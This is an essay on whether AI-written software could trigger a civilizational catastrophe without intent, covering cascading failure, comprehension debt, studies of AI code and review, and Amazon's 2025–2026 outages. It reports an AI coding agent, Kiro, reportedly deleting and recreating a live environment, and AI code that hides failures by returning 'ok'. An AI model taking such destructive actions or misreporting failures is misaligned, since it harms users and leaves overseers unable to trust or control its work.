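# Whether AI-generated software could cause a civilizational catastrophe without any intent to harm

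## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some writers on technology argue that software written by artificial intelligence could cause a disaster on the scale of a great war or pandemic, even if no person or machine intends harm. They worry about society's dependence on such software. Electricity grids, banks, hospitals, food distributors and armed forces run on software, and AI models write more and more of it. If people stop reading that code, a serious fault could shut down an essential service, the failure could spread to other services, and the engineers trying to repair it might find that nobody has ever understood the program.

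In the scenario, utilities, banks and their suppliers let AI models write most of the changes to their software over some years. One change contains a fault that no test catches, and it sits harmlessly in thousands of installations until an unusual combination of load and timing triggers it. Several electricity companies lose their control screens, or a payments network stops. Hospitals switch to generators, warehouses lose track of their deliveries and shops cannot take money. Military warning systems, which also need power and data links, lose some of their data while governments are already nervous. Engineers cannot find the fault. The economics writer Noah Smith has described a version that ends in starvation.

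AI-generated software, in this argument, means programs or changes to programs that an AI model wrote wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviewed them. Vibe coding is the extreme case, in which someone has an AI write software from plain-language requests and does not read the result. The entrepreneur Eric Ries (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk*, gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder had a model write every line of code. In February 2026 a security firm found Moltbook's whole database, including 1.5 million login tokens, open to anyone on the internet. Ries calls Moltbook a toy but worries about the same habit spreading to systems that matter. Comprehension debt, or cognitive debt, is the gap between the code an organization runs and the code that any person in it understands. It grows when a model adds code that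 nobody reads and when the people who knew the old code leave.

The argument concerns critical infrastructure, the services whose loss quickly endangers life or public order: electricity, water, food, payments, hospitals, communications, and defence. The argument has six conditions.

1. AI writes much of the code in critical infrastructure.
2. People do not understand that code.
3. Its faults escape testing, and many systems share them.
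4. Failure spreads between services.
5. Repair takes longer than stocks and manual fallback last.
6. The resulting harm reaches civilizational scale.

Condition 3 combines two ideas, latent defects and common-mode failure. A latent defect is a fault in running software that has no effect until certain conditions occur together. A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many separate systems because they share the same fault. Software is more prone to this than machinery because every copy of a faulty program will go wrong in the same way under the same conditions, whereas pumps wear out at different, unpredictable times.

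Condition 4 describes a cascading failure, in which each part that stops adds load to the parts still working or deprives them of something they need. Salil Kanhere, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, explained in TRT World's *When codes rule the world* that the digital economy depends on a handful of providers, so a fault at one of them can reach hospitals, government services and shops. Condition 5 compares how long a repair takes with how long people can manage without the software. They may be able to keep a service going by hand, which is called manual fallback, but like a stock of fuel or food, this lasts only so long. A three-day repair is an emergency in a hospital with two days of generator fuel but only an annoyance in a town with a week of food.

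If any one of conditions 3 to 6 fails, the result is milder. Without condition 3, the fault turns up in testing or stops a single company. Without condition 4, one service fails while the others keep running and help. If repair comes in time, the event is an expensive outage. If condition 6 fails, the outage may be terrible, but the world absorbs it. Conditions 1 and 2 make this a claim about AI. Without them, the other four describe a disaster that human programmers could cause just as well and have had decades to cause.

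The argument requires all six conditions, so its probability is the chance of condition 1, times the chance of condition 2 given condition 1, and so on through condition 6. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the total is about 53 percent, and if each has a 50 percent chance, it is less than 2 percent. With five steps at 90 percent and one at 10 percent, the total is about 6 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps affect one another. Code that nobody understands is harder to check and slower to repair, so anyone who accepts condition 2 should also consider conditions 3 and 5 more likely. An AI model that could diagnose such code would weaken that link, provided it could still run during a power outage.

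### How large a catastrophe

Condition 6 depends on what one counts as a catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is about risks that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". On the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book, an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, counts, even if some region of the world escapes unscathed. The editors saw no need to fix an exact line between the two. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, defines a global catastrophe as an event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, or more, and people now often cite the definition in that form.

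Ten million deaths is about one person in every 800 alive today, and $10 trillion is roughly a month of the world's economic output. A disaster can be large by one measure and small by the other, and a software disaster probably would be. A payments failure that lasted for weeks in the largest economies could conceivably cost $10 trillion while killing few people. That would meet the definition of a global catastrophe, but it would hardly be the end of civilization that the warnings describe.

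Civilizational collapse is more severe than a global catastrophe. It means a large and lasting loss of population, government and economic capacity across much of the world. Existential catastrophe is more severe still. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. A software failure could therefore kill an enormous number of people without being existential, if the survivors could eventually rebuild. On a weak reading, condition 6 requires only a global catastrophe, but most people who raise the alarm mean at least collapse.

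Software could meet the lower bar without killing anyone directly. According to the Oxford page, much of the damage from many destructive events comes from second-order effects on social order, and the scenario relies on these effects. Still, a frightening event can fall well short of the bar. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told the Guardian in 2026 to expect a "Chernobyl" of AI within about a year. The Italian newspaper Libero Quotidiano, in *Conti correnti bloccati*, reports his examples as an AI-based attack that blacks out part of a power system and an episode that disables the financial system for a week. Hinton added that people could recover from such an event. His power-grid example also falls outside the claim because it is an attack.

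### No attacker and no hostile AI

Harm does not count here if an attacker causes it by exploiting a flaw, even if an AI wrote the flaw and nobody understood it. The claim therefore covers only part of the danger of unread code, which is exposed to both accident and attack. A borderline case is a company that fears hackers and rushes out a repair that breaks its own systems. That failure counts because nobody attacked the company. The outages of November 2026 also count, since none involved an attack according to the press reports collected in Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*.

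Most discussions of AI risk used to divide it into misuse, where people use AI unethically and usually with malice, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on whoever took the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the engineer who should have been more careful. They also proposed a structural perspective for situations in which changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On a prominent though disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, which helped bring on a war even though the trains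 worked as intended.

They also show that an apparent accident can have a structural cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit.

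The immediate cause of a catastrophe from AI-generated software would be an accident, but the underlying causes would be structural. For example, an electricity company that has people read every line of its code would pay more and move more slowly than its rivals, and it would still depend on suppliers, banks and telephone networks that don't do the same. Its caution would lower the risk only a little.

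The word "accident" can also mislead. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warns about machine learning inside power plants, hospitals and weapons, where the AI itself makes decisions and may make them badly. AI-generated software is usually an ordinary program that follows its instructions as rigidly as one a person wrote, and the model that generated it may play no further part. The claim therefore has to rest on faults in the code that people fail to find and cannot repair, rather than on the known fragility of machine learning.

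*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types, based on who is accountable for the technology and what they expected or intended. If no unified group is chiefly accountable, the type is diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group, the result is bigger than expected when the group did not expect a major effect on society, and worse than expected when it expected a major effect but did not foresee a substantial risk. If it foresaw the risk but did not intend harm, the type is willful indifference. The last two types, weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states, apply only when the creators intended harm.

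The claim covers the first four types and excludes weaponization. It fits most naturally under diffusion of responsibility, because the code in a national payments system comes from many companies, many programmers and several AI models. Critch and Russell's example of that type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from different firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of US shares in minutes, a loss that people were able to reverse. If one supplier sold faulty code in the belief that it was sound, the type would instead be "worse than expected". If the supplier knew that nobody had checked the code and sold it anyway, the type would be "willful indifference", and the supplier could deserve a good deal of blame without having intended harm.

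The claim also excludes AI that pursues its own ends. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the risk from such "rogue" AI to causes within the system, and treat it separately from organizational accidents and from the competition that pushes firms to hand over control. A story in *TASRA* is closer to the present subject. It describes a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another until they exhaust the farmland and water people need. No one plans this outcome either, and auditors can make little sense of what the companies are doing. But the production web is dangerous because people cannot switch the machines off, whereas the scenario considered here involves machines that people cannot restart after the software fails.

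### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small faults become large accidents. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to an article in Big Think, a plumbing glitch, a maintenance crew's oversight, a valve that stuck open and confusing control-room indicators combined to cause it, without any earthquake or attack. Official investigators blamed the staff, but Perrow thought this unfair because the accident made sense only in retrospect. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will sooner or later produce such accidents however careful their operators are, and he identified two properties of those systems.

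Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another fast, with little slack in which to stop and think. Suppose that at a dinner party the oven, the kettle and the internet router share one electrical circuit. Someone boils the kettle, the circuit breaker trips, and the internet doorbell stops working, so the cook doesn't hear the guests ring and assumes they are late. This is interactive complexity, because nobody designed a connection between the kettle and the doorbell, and nobody in the kitchen can see one. How much it matters depends on what is in the oven. A stew will keep for an hour while the cook hunts for the breaker, but a soufflé is tightly coupled, because it will sink within minutes as the oven cools.

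The worst accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity lengthens the time people need to work out what has happened and tight coupling shortens the time they have. Condition 5 is another form of this problem, and condition 4 is how the failure spreads. Manual fallback and stocks help by loosening the coupling, which gives people more time to respond.

Perrow later applied these ideas to software in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011). He contrasted modular designs, in which separate parts keep a fault contained, with integrated ones, in which a small piece of code can compromise a much larger system. He blamed the spread of integrated designs on the commercial strategies of large, dominant companies. His subject was cyberattacks, but separating modules contains accidental faults much as it contains intrusions.

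Perrow also made a less famous argument, described in an article from the computing association USENIX, that most serious accidents come from mismanagement, too few resources and pressure to produce, rather than being the unpredictable, "normal" kind. The article's modern examples include the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout. If Perrow was right, several of the six conditions describe choices that managers could make differently, which weakens any claim that disaster is inevitable. Ries thinks AI tools make the bad choices easier, because programmers who feel they are working fast accept tighter deadlines and skip reviews.

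### Is software already failing as a system?

On 15 November 2026, just after outages at Microsoft and in US air traffic control, the programmer Jimmy Breck-McKye argued in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (2026) that something like this is already under way. The year's failures had no known immediate cause in common, but he sees in each a very complex system made of poor parts. One of his examples is PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October the security firm Wiz, with the help of AI tools, published a way to run any code on a PHP site by exploiting bugs that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Another example is a May attack on NPM, the main store of ready-made JavaScript code, where a single misconfiguration let an attacker tamper with packages that many other programs depended on.

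His explanation starts about ten years ago, well before AI wrote much code. Cloud computing let companies rent servers online and do without many of the people who used to run them. Open-source libraries let programmers use strangers' code instead of writing their own. Both saved labour, but as a result, he says, "everyone stopped knowing the details". Companies then merged their specialists into generalists, who had less power to raise the alarm when things started to go wrong. He calls AI both a cause and a symptom of the breakdown. He sees it as powerful, and corrosive if people use it unwisely, but says it arrived when people in the industry were already used to running code they did not know.

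Breck-McKye's essay does not measure whether software fails more often than it used to. The journalist Jason Koebler shares much of its diagnosis, but warns in *BREAKING: Everything* (2026) that after a run of outages people start to connect them all, including failures that would once have passed unnoticed. The PHP and NPM cases concern vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, so they fall outside the claim. They do support part of condition 3, because the PHP bugs were latent defects shared by a large part of the web. Those bugs date from before AI models wrote software in any quantity.

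Before Breck-McKye, Lawson (2022) described code that had become too complex for its maintainers. *The collapse of complex software* draws on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who attributed the fall of ancient societies to the diminishing returns of complexity and understood collapse as a rapid loss of complexity. Lawson described large firms with systems that no one fully understands, to which each new team adds another layer until new managers scrap the whole system and start again. Though wasteful, this cycle has kept many software companies going. Lawson feared that it depends on hiring ever more engineers, and that a shrinking workforce could leave such systems impossible to maintain. Replacement is also harder for infrastructure, because a grid operator whose software has just stopped can't keep the old system running while building a new one, as a firm usually can.

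Programmers have relied for decades on code they never read, so one could object that AI adds nothing new. Ries answers with the case of XZ Utils, a widely used library in which someone planted a secret entry point. He says a developer who uses such a library at least knows where their own understanding stops. Someone who vibe-codes does not, because they have watched the program come together feature by feature under their own name. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what people believe about their knowledge more than how much they know. How much they know matters more for repair, and the difference there may be that a library normally has maintainers who understand it, while code that a model wrote for one company may have nobody who does.

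In *Why is Everything Breaking?* (2026), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney doubt that AI-generated code is the main cause of software failures. They blame technical debt, meaning shortcuts that firms take for speed and never fix, and layoffs that remove the people who knew how the old systems worked. On their account, a company pursuing AI-era productivity can lose the understanding it needs to maintain its existing software, even if it ships no faulty code from a model. That could lead to conditions 2 and 5 without condition 1. They also think outsiders are unlikely to learn whether a model's code caused a given private outage, since companies have AI investments to defend. Most of the evidence about large failures therefore concerns code that people wrote, and evidence about what AI changes has to come mainly from studies of programmers at work.

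## What people understand of the code that AI writes

### How much code AI writes

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Such figures measure the share of new lines or changes that a company credits to a model. They don't show how much of that code a person read, or whether a person designed it in detail before the model wrote it.

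The share of code that AI writes is a share of new code, and most organizations also run a great deal of old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before they go into a program, as AI-authored. But the company's code had grown only from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, so unless its developers rewrote a lot of it, most of what the company ran was older than the AI tools. Developers who took up AI raised their output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

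*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate the share of code written by AI by running a detector over the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The detector attributed between 25 and 45 percent of files to AI, depending on the programming language. Java and C, which are common in large, long-lived systems, came near the bottom. However, the detector was right on only about 72 percent of test files, half of which people had written, which implies that it wrongly flagged nearly three in ten of the human-written files. A project with no AI code could therefore score higher than the 25 percent reported for Java. This makes the percentages unreliable, though the ranking of languages may still be informative. Bodkin and colleagues counted only changes with visible traces of an AI tool, and found them in 17 percent of pull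 requests to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. That figure is a minimum, since much AI use leaves no trace.

Condition 1 is therefore already true of the companies that make AI and of at least one software firm that adopted it eagerly. None of these figures comes from a grid operator, a water company or a payments network. AI has made the least difference in old code, so condition 1 is still mostly a prediction for critical infrastructure.

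### A program and its theory

Judging condition 2 requires some idea of what it means to understand a program. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the best-known account in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory in their heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world and why it has the form it has, and can see how to change the program without spoiling the design.

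One of his cases concerns two groups of programmers. The first wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The second wanted to extend it and had the full source code, ample documentation and the first group's advice, but still proposed additions that would have wrecked the design. The first group spotted these at once and showed how to do the same job simply within the existing structure.

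Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. He doubted that newcomers could rebuild the theory from documents, and thought they would often do better to write the program again.

Comprehension debt is the current form of Naur's problem, except that a program may now be dead from the start. In Naur's account, a program starts out alive because somebody has to form a theory of it in order to write it. A person who asks a model for a payments module in two sentences and accepts the result may have no such theory. They could avoid this by working out the design first and questioning the model until every part made sense, but some people at the AI companies admit that they no longer do. Bodkin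 and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code. These anecdotes come from people with unusually good tools, and they don't show how common the habit is.

### A trial with 52 developers

The cleanest evidence on how AI affects understanding comes from a randomized trial at Anthropic. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. All used Python, a common programming language, every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Both groups could search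 the web.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. In the other, they wrote a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind the library, reading code, and finding and diagnosing faults. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that Python syntax errors, which an AI query or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less.

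The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The often-quoted "17 percent lower" is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in a hundred. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

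The gap was widest on debugging, the skill that matters most for condition 5. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI got more practice. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to work them out, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39 percent. Another four relied on it to find their bugs and averaged 24 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 percent, and the two who had it write code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the differences may reflect the habits of more careful programmers rather than the way they used the assistant. Still, the 86 percent average suggests that people can come to understand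 code a model wrote if they spend time on it.

The trial covered an hour's work with one small library, Trio, and participants took the quiz minutes later. They earned a flat fee, and none had a job that depended on learning Trio. Many were experienced programmers, but all were beginners with this library, so the trial did not measure what happens to an engineer who has maintained the same system for ten years. Such an expert might use AI heavily and lose little understanding, at least at first. Participants also did not have to understand how hundreds of programs fit together, which repairing a payments network might require. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, but they did not test any.

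There is also some evidence that developers learn from working with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37 percent of whom described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some had learned new skills in the process, but others may have delivered code that they could not have written and could not judge. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

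### Reading three times as much

A team can also understand code that none of its members wrote, as long as somebody reads it. In code review, a colleague checks each change before it enters the codebase. This catches some faults and means that a second person knows what the change does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight developers each write 500 lines of code a week and spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes, at 100 lines an hour. The team writes and reads 4,000 lines a week, so two people know each line, its author and its reader. Then the developers hand the writing to AI, and output triples to 12,000 lines while the reading hours stay the same. One person now knows each of the 4,000 lines they read, and nobody knows the other 8,000. After 50 working weeks, the team has 400,000 lines that no person has read. To keep up, each developer would have to read for 15 hours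 a week instead of five, or skim three times as fast.

A tripling in the code each person submits is realistic. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, a median increase of 183 percent per person. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, both on changes with signs of AI use and on changes without them.

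He and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code to review grew even faster than the number of pull requests. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, however many arrived. AI review programs filled the gap, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

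Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and after an AI-authored change developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is good evidence against the idea that unread code soon fails, but weaker evidence about latent defects, which could stay hidden for longer than the study ran. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain, and that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes.

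### Upkeep and hidden errors

Critical software has to survive years of changes, so it matters whether AI models can maintain programs, not just write them. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tests this on real Python projects. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a project's history, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes. One AI agent works out what the program still lacks and writes a short list of requirements, then a second agent writes the code. They repeat this up to 20 times.

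The researchers tested 20 models. Most of them broke something that had previously worked in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. On the tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 scored higher than the human programmers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored lower on an index of how easy the code is to maintain.

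Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, isolated the effect of who wrote the code. They took 1,377 tasks from existing tests of coding ability, emptied out some functions, and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only agent versions that passed the same tests as the human original. An agent then attempted the next task twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent's. Agents usually did worse on the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, though in four of the 16 comparisons they did as well or better. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

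Parris (2026) also discusses error handling in *AIRA*, and suspects that AI-generated code tends to fail quietly. He gives the example of a function that saves data. If the save fails, the version he considers typical of people stops and produces an error, while the version he considers typical of AI writes a warning to a log and returns "ok". In a hospital pharmacy, a function like the second could lose a day's orders while every screen showed that they had gone through.

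Parris compared 955 files written by AI agents with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. His scanner found 0.435 serious error-hiding patterns per AI file and 0.242 per human file, or 1.8 times as many. Most of the excess came from code that catches an error and carries on. Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and the two groups were about the same on several other checks. Parris built the scanner himself, and some of the patterns it flags are harmless in context, so the 1.8 figure is uncertain. But Patel and colleagues also found a problem with error handling, using a different method, which makes the general direction easier to believe. Parris thinks the cause is that training rewards a program that returns a wrong answer over one that crashes, but he has not tested this.

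Hidden errors are relevant to condition 3, because a test that only checks whether a program finishes will pass code that hides its failures. AI reviewers may miss them too. Parris gave one model three files in which his scanner had found problems, and the model passed two of them on every check the scanner had failed. That is a very small experiment, but the company in the study by He and colleagues now relies on AI reviewers for most of its changes.

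Shared models could also be a new cause of common-mode failure. Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suspect that the developers had used the same models. If so, two companies with no supplier or library in common could still have the same fault because their programmers asked the same model for the same thing. This is uncertain because the study's detector of AI-written code is poor, and even its results attribute more than 75 percent of the vulnerabilities to people. None of these studies observed a large failure. Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 come closest, but people dispute what part AI played in them.

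### Whether any of this is new

One objection is that people never understood large systems either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on only 39 percent of changes even before AI use rose sharply. The firms Lawson described had systems that no one could understand before AI wrote much code, and Naur described dead programs in 1985.

This is a good objection to the claim that condition 2 is new, but it does not show that the condition is harmless. Nobody needed to understand a whole system as long as each part had an author who could explain it. Authors forget and leave, but that usually takes years, and until then an engineer with a broken system can find out whom to ask. With unread AI code, there may never have been anyone to ask. In the invented example, the team adds 8,000 such lines every week. AI therefore changes how much of a system nobody has ever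 understood, and for critical infrastructure that amount is unknown.

Another reply is that people need to understand code less as models get better at writing it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is that the best scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in open-source programs, rose from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in roughly two years. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always beat its older ones, with the largest gains in 2026. AI companies have since released stronger models than the ones Chen's and Patel's teams tested, so the failure rates above are probably too high for current models.

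Better models make condition 3 less likely, but the effect is smaller if the amount of code keeps growing. If models halve the faults per line while the amount of code triples, total faults rise by half. Better models may also make condition 2 more likely, since people have little reason to read code that is nearly always right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that automation leaves human operators with the hardest cases and deprives them of the practice they need to handle them. AI may also be able to repair the code it writes, which would make condition 5 less likely.

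### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a direct check on condition 2. A comprehension auditor would examine whether the people responsible for a piece of software understand it, much as a financial auditor examines a company's accounts. The auditors would work inside the company and choose a component, an experiment or a major change. They would then question its makers at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles an oral examination. The makers could use tools to find and display their work, but they would have to answer in their own words and without AI.

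A company's staff would have to explain the code's design, how it behaves, how it fails and why they made the choices they did. No one person would have to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until someone could. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs are more likely to bluff.

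A company could audit a random sample of its work instead of all of it. If a share p of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99 percent chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would. Random audits can therefore show that a company no longer understands much of its code, but they are unlikely to find the one misunderstood component that might bring down a network.

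Nobody has tried the scheme yet. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for the few companies at the frontier of AI research, where they fear that models will build their successors without enough human oversight. They think it could extend to other software but would be hard to scale, since auditors need to know as much as the people they examine. Competition could also push companies to weaken the audits, and the proposal's main remedy is a rule that binds all of them. When an expert leaves, the proposal requires those who extend that person's work to show that they understand it, within about two months for important systems. It has no such rule for code that nobody is changing, which is a gap for infrastructure because a latent defect can sit in such code for years after its makers have gone.

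## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 and the dispute over AI's part

Amazon's engineers use the same AI coding tools that the company sells to its customers. Between December 2025 and March 2026, several Amazon systems failed, and some insiders linked the failures to those tools. Leaked documents and two public rebuttals from Amazon make this the best-documented dispute over whether AI has brought down a large service.

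Amazon's worst outage of the period came earlier. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that rents computing to other companies, failed and took thousands of apps, payment systems and workplaces offline for hours (Rooprai 2026, Reuters). Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage spread between services as condition 4 describes, and much further than any of the failures that people have linked to AI.

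### Kiro deletes an environment

In mid-December 2025 some AWS customers lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The four said it began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

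Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

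The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts and differ mainly on which event to call the cause. An engineer with too many permissions could certainly have deleted the environment by hand, but a person would probably have hesitated to do something as drastic as deleting a live service in order to change it. Amazon responded by making a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help on either account.

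Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another disruption, this one involving the company's Amazon Q Developer tool. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second event at AWS was entirely false, but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon.

### The shop fails in March 2026

Amazon's retail site failed repeatedly in early March. On 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, and named Amazon's assistant Q as a partial cause.

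The outage on 5 March was much larger. It began at about 2 p.m. on the US east coast and had mostly cleared by 8:15 p.m. Customers could not check out, see prices reliably or open their order histories. Reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000, though the site counts only people who report a problem. Amazon told Reuters that the cause was "a software code deployment", meaning a change released to the live site, and that it had fixed the problem. According to the documents described by NDTV, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, and the outage happened because someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

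If those figures are right, about 98 percent of the orders lost in the two incidents came from the incident that the documents attribute to a skipped procedure. This weakens the popular account that AI broke Amazon's store, although skipping an approval step would also let through a bad change from an AI model.

On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind the shop, held a "deep dive" meeting on the failures. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had widespread effects, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

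Amazon then said in a second rebuttal that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not identify the incident, though the reported role of Q suggests it was most likely the one on 2 March. The company maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let an engineering team's mistake have too wide an effect. That is hard to accept in full, since the mistake was following the AI tool's advice.

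Someone may have made the deletion from the note to hide an embarrassing truth, or because they checked the incidents and found that the first draft overstated AI's part. Amazon sells these tools, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the second explanation. The Financial Times relied mostly on anonymous sources, and Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

### Sign-off and slower release

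The Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the same rule. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

Business Insider's documents described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the systems that affect shoppers most directly. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reset seems to have applied to changes whether or not AI had helped write them, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial, unlike the reported sign-off rule.

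Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and some using fixed rules that give the same answer every time. In December 2026 AWS showed a tool that combines the two, Project C2, which has AI agents write a formal description of what a program should do and then check the code against it. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*, the tool found nearly 800 reproducible bugs, some of which could destroy data, in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. People probably introduced most of these latent bugs. Tools like this could make condition 3 less likely for both human and AI code.

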